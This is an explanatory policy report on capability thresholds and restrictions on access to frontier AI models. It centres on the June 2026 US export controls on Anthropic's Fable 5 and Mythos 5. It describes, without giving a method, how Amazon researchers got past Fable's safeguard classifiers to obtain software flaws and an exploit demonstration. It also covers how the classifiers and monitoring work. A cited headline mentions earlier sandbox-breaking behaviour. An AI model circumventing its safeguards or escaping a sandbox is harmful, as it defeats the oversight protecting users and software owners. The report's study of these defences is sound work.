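# Capability thresholds as grounds for restricting access to frontier AI models, and what governments owe the public in explanation

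## What capability thresholds are and how access to a model can be restricted

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model becomes subject to extra duties or restrictions. One example is the ability to break into a company's network without human help. AI companies use thresholds in their own safety policies, and governments have begun to use them too, because a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at attacking it. In 2026 the United States also restricted who could use particular models. Its order of 12 June led Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer.

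When may a government keep the public from using a model, and what must it tell the public when it does? *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published later that month by the British defence think tank RUSI, described decisions about access as moving out of open politics and into national security. National security officials often act on secret evidence, so the people who lose access may be unable to judge whether the danger was real. But a government that waits until it can publish its evidence may act too late.

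### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is, because newer models are more capable.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from helping with dangerous tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2. Classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, block Fable from writing code that exploits a security flaw and from most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model but looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Both have the same underlying skills, and the safeguards determine how much of them a user can access. Safeguards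 also block some legitimate work. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might obtain attack code by presenting the request as a classroom exercise. A jailbreak is narrow if it works for a few tasks, such as those involving one type of software flaw, and universal if it works across most of what the safeguards cover.

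Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. If a student needs a week to find a certain flaw using a search engine and an older model, and a day using the new one, the uplift is six days.

Added risk is the harm expected with public access to a model, minus the harm expected without it:

added risk = expected harm with public access − expected harm without public access

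In a hypothetical case, criminals would do $500 million of damage next year with existing tools, and $530 million if a new model were public. The model's added risk is $30 million. The other $500 million is a reason to improve computer security, but not to restrict this model. The added risk can be negative if defenders with access to the model fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

Uplift is how much a model helps a particular person with a particular task. The risk a model adds to society also depends on how many people would misuse it, how strong their targets' defences are and what alternatives are available. A capability threshold refers only to what the model can do, so a model may pass it and add very little risk, for instance because an equally capable one is already free to download.

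### Forms of access

How a government can restrict access to a model depends mostly on where the model runs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Some developers post a model's weights for download. The model then runs on machines that neither the developer nor the government controls, and users can remove the safeguards by training it a little further. A US executive order published in the Federal Register (2023) listed the removal of safeguards among the security risks of publicly posted weights. A government can still order a website to take the file down and punish people who pass it on, but it cannot recall the copies, so a restriction can work fully only before release.

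Many of the most capable models run only on servers belonging to their developer or a cloud company. Businesses and programmers pay to use them through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Everyone else uses a consumer app such as claude.ai. The developer can shut off either kind of access overnight, and a government with legal authority over the developer can require it to do so.

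A company usually knows more about a business customer, who signs a contract and has a billing address, than about an app user, whose account may amount to little more than an email address. This matters when a restriction applies only to some people. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but according to a law firm's account on Mondaq, Anthropic's access controls could not distinguish them from US citizens, so the company blocked everyone.

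The narrowest form of access is for trusted partners, which are organisations that get early or exclusive use of a model, such as a security firm that tests its own products with it. Because the partners are few and known by name, a developer or a government can add or remove them one at a time. The group can grow, though. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-tier verification programme, where security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work.

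Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo all the effects of its release, even when the model runs on a company's servers. Users keep the code and answers they have already obtained, including any working attack. A competitor may have trained its own model on the outputs, a practice known as distillation, which Help Net Security lists among the things Anthropic is trying to prevent. If thieves have copied the weights, the developer has no more control over that copy than if it had published the model. A late restriction on a hosted model is therefore still quite effective, but less so than the same restriction before release.

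### Why the first thresholds counted computation

The first legal thresholds for general-purpose models were based on the number of arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, that a computer performs while training the model, not on the model's ability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) put GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times the figure for its predecessor GPT-2.

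The European Union's AI Act classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", according to *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The legal test is therefore capability, with computation as a proxy. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this class when the count is lower. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and protect the model against theft, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

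The American threshold was ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports covered the company's training plans, its protection of the weights and the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 was above the European threshold but below the American one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

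Belfield gives a practical reason for counting computation even though ability was the concern. Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen it or done harm with it. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it begins. A high computation threshold also spares small developers. In 2024 only a few companies could afford training at that scale, and they did it once or twice a year, so the burden of regulation fell on firms that could easily bear it.

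Belfield's argument rests on the stated assumption that more computation will keep producing more ability fairly regularly. He adds that significant improvements in training methods would weaken the case. If next year's methods get the same ability out of a tenth of the computation, a fixed threshold will miss models that it was meant to catch. To address this problem, Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls the Act's computation threshold an "initial threshold" and says it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks of what models can do.

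For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the American order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Its drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it was trained on biology, but a count of operations doesn't show what a model was trained on.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to its risk, and that training computation is a very imperfect one because it is less directly related to risk. The paper recommends using training computation as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not for high-stakes decisions such as whether to allow a release, which measured capabilities and estimated risk should inform. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes the European system similarly. Training computation selects the models, and later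 capability tests determine how strict the requirements become.

The weakness of thresholds based on training operations is clearest in decisions about access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come from the same underlying model, so they must have taken nearly the same number of operations to train. Yet Anthropic offers one to the general public and the other mainly to organisations it has checked, a difference that no count of operations could justify. A test of ability is at least relevant to the decision. In a test that Anthropic designed and ran itself, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws that other people had already published, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A government could set a score on a test like that as its threshold. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 takes roughly this approach, using a classified benchmark of cyber skill.

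The change removes the advantage Belfield saw in computation. Nobody can measure a model's ability before the model exists, so a threshold based on ability takes effect late, when the developer has already spent the money to build the model and is eager to release it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the companies' policies, the AI Act and the 2023 order all set out what a developer must do as a model's abilities increase, but contain little about who may then have access to them. Until 2026, a developer could therefore meet every duty and still have no guidance on whether to sell the model to everyone, to a few hundred firms or to nobody.

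### The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber skill. In tests, the model had found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, including some unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic reasoned that wide access could speed up attacks as well as defence.

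Anthropic shared the model through a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software also received access. They could use the model only for security work, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

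Anthropic expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to reach the same level of capability before long. It wanted to give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities in widely used software before that happened. This argument supports withholding a model temporarily, and it weakens as the vulnerabilities are fixed and rival models catch up.

Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which gains commercially when people believe its product is formidable. Some of it was specific enough for outsiders to examine. The company described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had already repaired both. For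 many flaws still open to attack, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once the company releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. All this is reasonable proof that the model could find real flaws, but much weaker evidence of how much harm public access would have done, which depends on what attackers could already do without the model.

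Anthropic's decision to withhold its strongest model also fell outside its system of thresholds. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out those thresholds and the precautions that go with them. The company used its own judgement, and no formal rule required the decision.

That made withholding the model a public matter, because a private company had decided which banks, software firms and charities could search their systems with the best tool available, while everyone else waited. RUSI described the standards for access as fragmented and ad hoc, with each developer setting its own, and said governments were trying to regain some control. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level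 model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient to selling a public version. The US government intervened three days after the release.

### Main events, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public and shares it through Project Glasswing.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government testing of frontier models before release.
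- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models without a licence, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and access starts to return the next day, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).
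- **1 August:** The White House meets the deadline for its testing framework but keeps the contents secret, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
- **6 October:** Anthropic announces that Glasswing partners will move into its new three-tier verification programme.
- **3 December:** Six companies in a White House AI accord agree to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

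## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. The legal journal Just Security noted soon after the order that the government had published neither the text nor its reasons. Public knowledge of the order comes from Anthropic's posts, from reporters who saw the government's letters, and from officials and company insiders, most of whom spoke anonymously.

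### The launch and Amazon's warning

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. It said that none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak.

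It is less clear whether officials had agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), published two days later, reports Anthropic's claim that it had received explicit approval. Executive Order 14409, a week old at the time, provided only for voluntary testing, so the company had no formal approval to obtain.

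Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The finding reached the government on Thursday 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had already told Anthropic when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day and said he was also worried about the cyber skills of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

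*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback on the model. Amazon declined to give details. If officials did ask, they were deliberately checking the model after its launch; otherwise, they learned of the bypass largely by luck.

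At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic denies that the technique in Amazon's report did this.

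Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Axios reported that a couple of weeks earlier they had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved by the administration, and that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted.

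### The calls and the shutdown on 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials met to discuss a response. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two officials told Cai and Haslett they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and were speaking to him by phone within 75 minutes.

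An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Amodei joined three calls that day with roughly half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards, but he did not persuade them. A White House official said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". According to a senior White House official, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a "bad decision".

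Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer because it could not distinguish the foreign customers from the rest. Its older models stayed available.

### What the letter contained

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the main clause from a copy Bloomberg saw. Under that clause, Anthropic had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any foreign person "wherever located".

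The clause expressly included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let an Indian engineer on a work visa in its San Francisco office use Fable, just as it did for a customer in Delhi. Lutnick set no end date. He explained how to apply for a licence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

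According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), he gave two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence users. Several specialists doubt that either covers a model that customers reach over the internet.

News agencies that saw the letter differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters, in a report Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said he cited the possibility that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The reports could both be accurate if Lutnick named a kind of danger but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic also complained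 that the letter lacked "specific details" of the national security concern. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI who had read the letter, described it as mostly "a bunch of legalese" in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (2026).

The jailbreak alone doesn't easily explain the order's scope. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations that Anthropic trusted. Fear that foreign intelligence services might obtain the underlying model better explains why Mythos was included. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti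 could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

### The two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advises the administration informally, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and officials reluctantly imposed the controls. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

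A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The same official said Amodei's position baffled colleagues who had heard him compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. Another senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the order. Fox's sources added that the government had told Anthropic in advance that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order.

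Much of the government's complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the bypass instead of dismissing it as isolated. An administration official said that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. If the bypass gave users capabilities at that level, officials had good reason to act within a day, before users could collect working attack code.

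Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its 12 June statement, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. At launch, it had warned that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It planned instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch them by monitoring use, and it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, all developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

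People close to the company also rejected the officials' version of the talks. One told Cai and Haslett that "there was never any begging", and that the company got only a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. A source told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix a problem. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

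On 30 June Anthropic published the results of its own tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results hold up, the technique gave attackers little they didn't already have. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code.

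The two accounts of Friday's talks conflict less than the quotations suggest. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. ran out at 2:30, and the letter came almost three hours later, so officials could have both issued an abrupt ultimatum and talked with Anthropic for hours. Even by the officials' account, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. That falls short of the flat refusal Sacks described, but it still left Fable on sale. The accounts still conflict on whether officials had told Anthropic enough for it to judge their request.

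### The cybersecurity leaders' open letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of security professionals published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories by that evening, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. Reuters later counted more than 80 and the trade publication SC Media more than 100.

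The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. They argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could do what had alarmed the government. They also said security professionals had joked about Fable's strict safeguards on launch day.

Stamos told Axios that officials seemed worried about Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, code showing that a flaw is real. An attacker can work from one, but a security team also needs it to understand what to repair. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. Fable could not search the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security flaws on request, and Amazon had not claimed it could.

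One of the signatories, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, had read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given her the report, so the company had picked its own reviewer, but she had seen the evidence. The officials who cited the NSA's check did not say what the agency had found.

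### The talks and the letter of 26 June

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. On Monday 15 June they met officials and researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, at the Commerce Department. According to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), officials still believed that users could use Fable to access Mythos's stronger cyber skills, and Anthropic still thought the concern was overblown. The talks ended with the controls in place. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about what they saw as a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

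Talks progressed after Anthropic changed negotiators. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, met Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. The June order still applied to Fable 5 and to everyone else's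 access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, even though the jailbreak had been found in the other one. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models. Officials could review a list of about a hundred institutions, but they had no comparable way to check the general public.

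### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Reuters saw his letter, and DW and the law firm behind Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) both list three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

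The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has broken one.

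Anthropic's post of the same day was more specific, though its promises may not match the private terms exactly. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised government testers early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

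According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that senior officials had considered weak enough to justify the shutdown.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services on 1 July, with the large cloud platforms to follow. When the controls ended, the company was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for American and foreign Glasswing partners.

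### The state of the evidence

In the table, "documented" means that one of the parties published the fact or that reporters saw it in a government letter.

| Matter | Documented | Disputed | Rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on 9 June | Anthropic released both models after testing that, it says, involved the US government | Whether Anthropic properly honoured the new executive order | Officials had several notices of the launch and did not object |
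| Amazon's report | Researchers got past Fable's safeguards and obtained a list of flaws and one exploit demonstration | Whether the bypass opened Mythos-level abilities | Jassy raised it on an unrelated call; the administration had asked for feedback; five other companies also called |
| Talks on 12 June | The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. | Whether Amodei refused to fix the bypass; whether officials offered a real choice | The 90-minute deadline; the NSA's check; the hours of "begging" |
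| Letter of 12 June | A licence requirement for all foreign nationals, a threat of penalties and a reference to foreign military intelligence | Whether export law covers models that run on a company's servers | None of the main terms |
| Chinese access to Mythos | Anthropic says the White House did not raise it in talks about the jailbreak | Whether it contributed to the order | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access |
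| Letters of 26 and 30 June | Partial and then full lifting, three commitments and a right to reimpose the controls | Whether the original safeguards were good enough | Amodei's hands-off role helped the talks |

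## Setting the threshold

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for deciding whether one jailbreak made Fable too dangerous to sell. Anthropic measured the jailbreak against other public models, while officials measured the underlying model against its rivals, and both could have been right. A threshold written in advance would at least have settled which comparison to use.

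### What a threshold has to specify

Suppose a government adopted this threshold for cyberattacks (the figures are invented). A model crosses it if, with its safeguards off, it enables people with a computing degree but no hacking experience to take over a regional electricity company's control network, an attack that would do at least $100 million of damage. With the best tools already public, these novices succeed in 2% of attempts. Testers have them use the model against 50 simulated networks, and the model crosses the threshold if at least 10 attempts succeed. If 7, 8 or 9 succeed, officials treat the model as having crossed the threshold until they have tested it again.

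This threshold specifies a harmful task, the kind of actor the model would help, a baseline for what that actor could do without the model, the size of the harm, a test, a pass mark and a margin for error. The threshold fails if any of these is missing, and how it fails depends on which one.

A threshold defined only as "advanced hacking" covers both a model that finds flaws for repair teams and one that breaks into networks on its own. Alex Stamos drew roughly this distinction in June, between writing a proof of concept and running an autonomous attack.

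Who uses the model matters because there are far more computing graduates than professional hackers. If experts run the test, a model that saves an expert an afternoon may get the same score as one that turns a graduate into a competent attacker. Amazon's researchers were professionals, so their success with Fable was weak evidence of what an amateur could have done with it.

Without a baseline, a threshold can cover models that give novices no more help than existing tools do. The baseline also needs a date, and it must specify whether rival AI models count as existing tools. Much of the June dispute was about that last question.

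A cyberattack threshold that does not specify the size of the harm would cover both defacing a bakery's website and cutting off a city's power. The size of the harm is also the part of the threshold that testers can check least directly. They cannot cause the damage to measure it, so they have to estimate it from results on a simulated network.

If a threshold doesn't name a test, the developer and the government can each run their own and get different answers, because results depend on the tools, time and money the testers allow. Leaving out the cutoff score is worse, because officials then decide whether a score is too high after they have seen it and know whose model it is.

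The threshold needs a margin for error because test results vary by chance. Take a model that gives novices a 20% chance of success, exactly the level at which the invented threshold should catch it. If the 50 attempts are independent, fewer than 10 will succeed in about 44% of tests, so a strict mark of 10 would miss the model almost half the time. If officials act at 7 successes, they miss it about 10% of the time, but they also restrict safer models more often. A model that gives novices only a 10% chance would reach 10 successes in about 2% of tests and 7 successes in about 23%. Whoever sets the margin has to weigh these two errors against each other, and more test attempts reduce both.

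### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the June order. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to set up a system of testing and early access: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA.

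Paragraph (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public text describes the harmful task only as "advanced cyber capabilities" and specifies no actor, baseline, size of harm, pass mark or margin. The Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress that the order doesn't define its central term. The classified document may well contain all the missing details. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order doesn't require complete secrecy.

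Under the same paragraph, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that this official runs an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). There is a good reason to choose the NSA, since it knows more than a standards body does about how foreign states attack networks and can compare a model's skill with theirs.

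The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models by it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The director also leads a likely customer for the models, while deciding which ones the government should see early. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff.

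Under the voluntary framework in paragraph (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Because the threshold is secret, asking is the only certain way to find out, and a company that would rather not show officials its unfinished model has to guess.

The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a leaked earlier draft had allowed 90. The release to partners may itself come weeks before the public release. The paragraph has no provision for what happens if the testers find something alarming. It gives officials no power to extend the review and sets no standard the developer must meet before going ahead. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways dangerous models could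 get through: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks.

Under the last part of paragraph (b), developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure such as power and water. The order has no criteria for choosing among the thousands of organisations that could claim to serve that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital network or a small utility could judge whether it qualifies.

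Under paragraph (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created one by executive order without a statute authorising it. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence for Fable under export law ten days later without contradicting the order.

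Critics with quite different politics regard the scheme as compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites two cases from the same month: the withdrawal of Fable, and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The cases show why a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review when the same government has just taken a competitor's product off the market. They don't show that officials used the procedures in section 3, which didn't yet exist.

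More than two months after the framework's August deadline, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions the public could not answer.

### Published thresholds

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open up new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

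OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* places a model at the High level for cyber skills if it can either develop working zero-day exploits that succeed remotely against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) contains the current wording of the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

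Unlike the order's public text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches a consequence to each level. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

These definitions specify the task much better than "advanced cyber capabilities" does, but they still depend on judgement. OpenAI gives no number for "many", no test for "hardened" and no baseline. The company does allow a margin for error. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* of 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI had therefore taken precautions for more than three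 weeks before confirming the danger.

A company can also rewrite its thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework just as Astra approached the Critical level. The revision may make the framework stricter, but a government that borrowed a company's definition would need to specify which version it was using.

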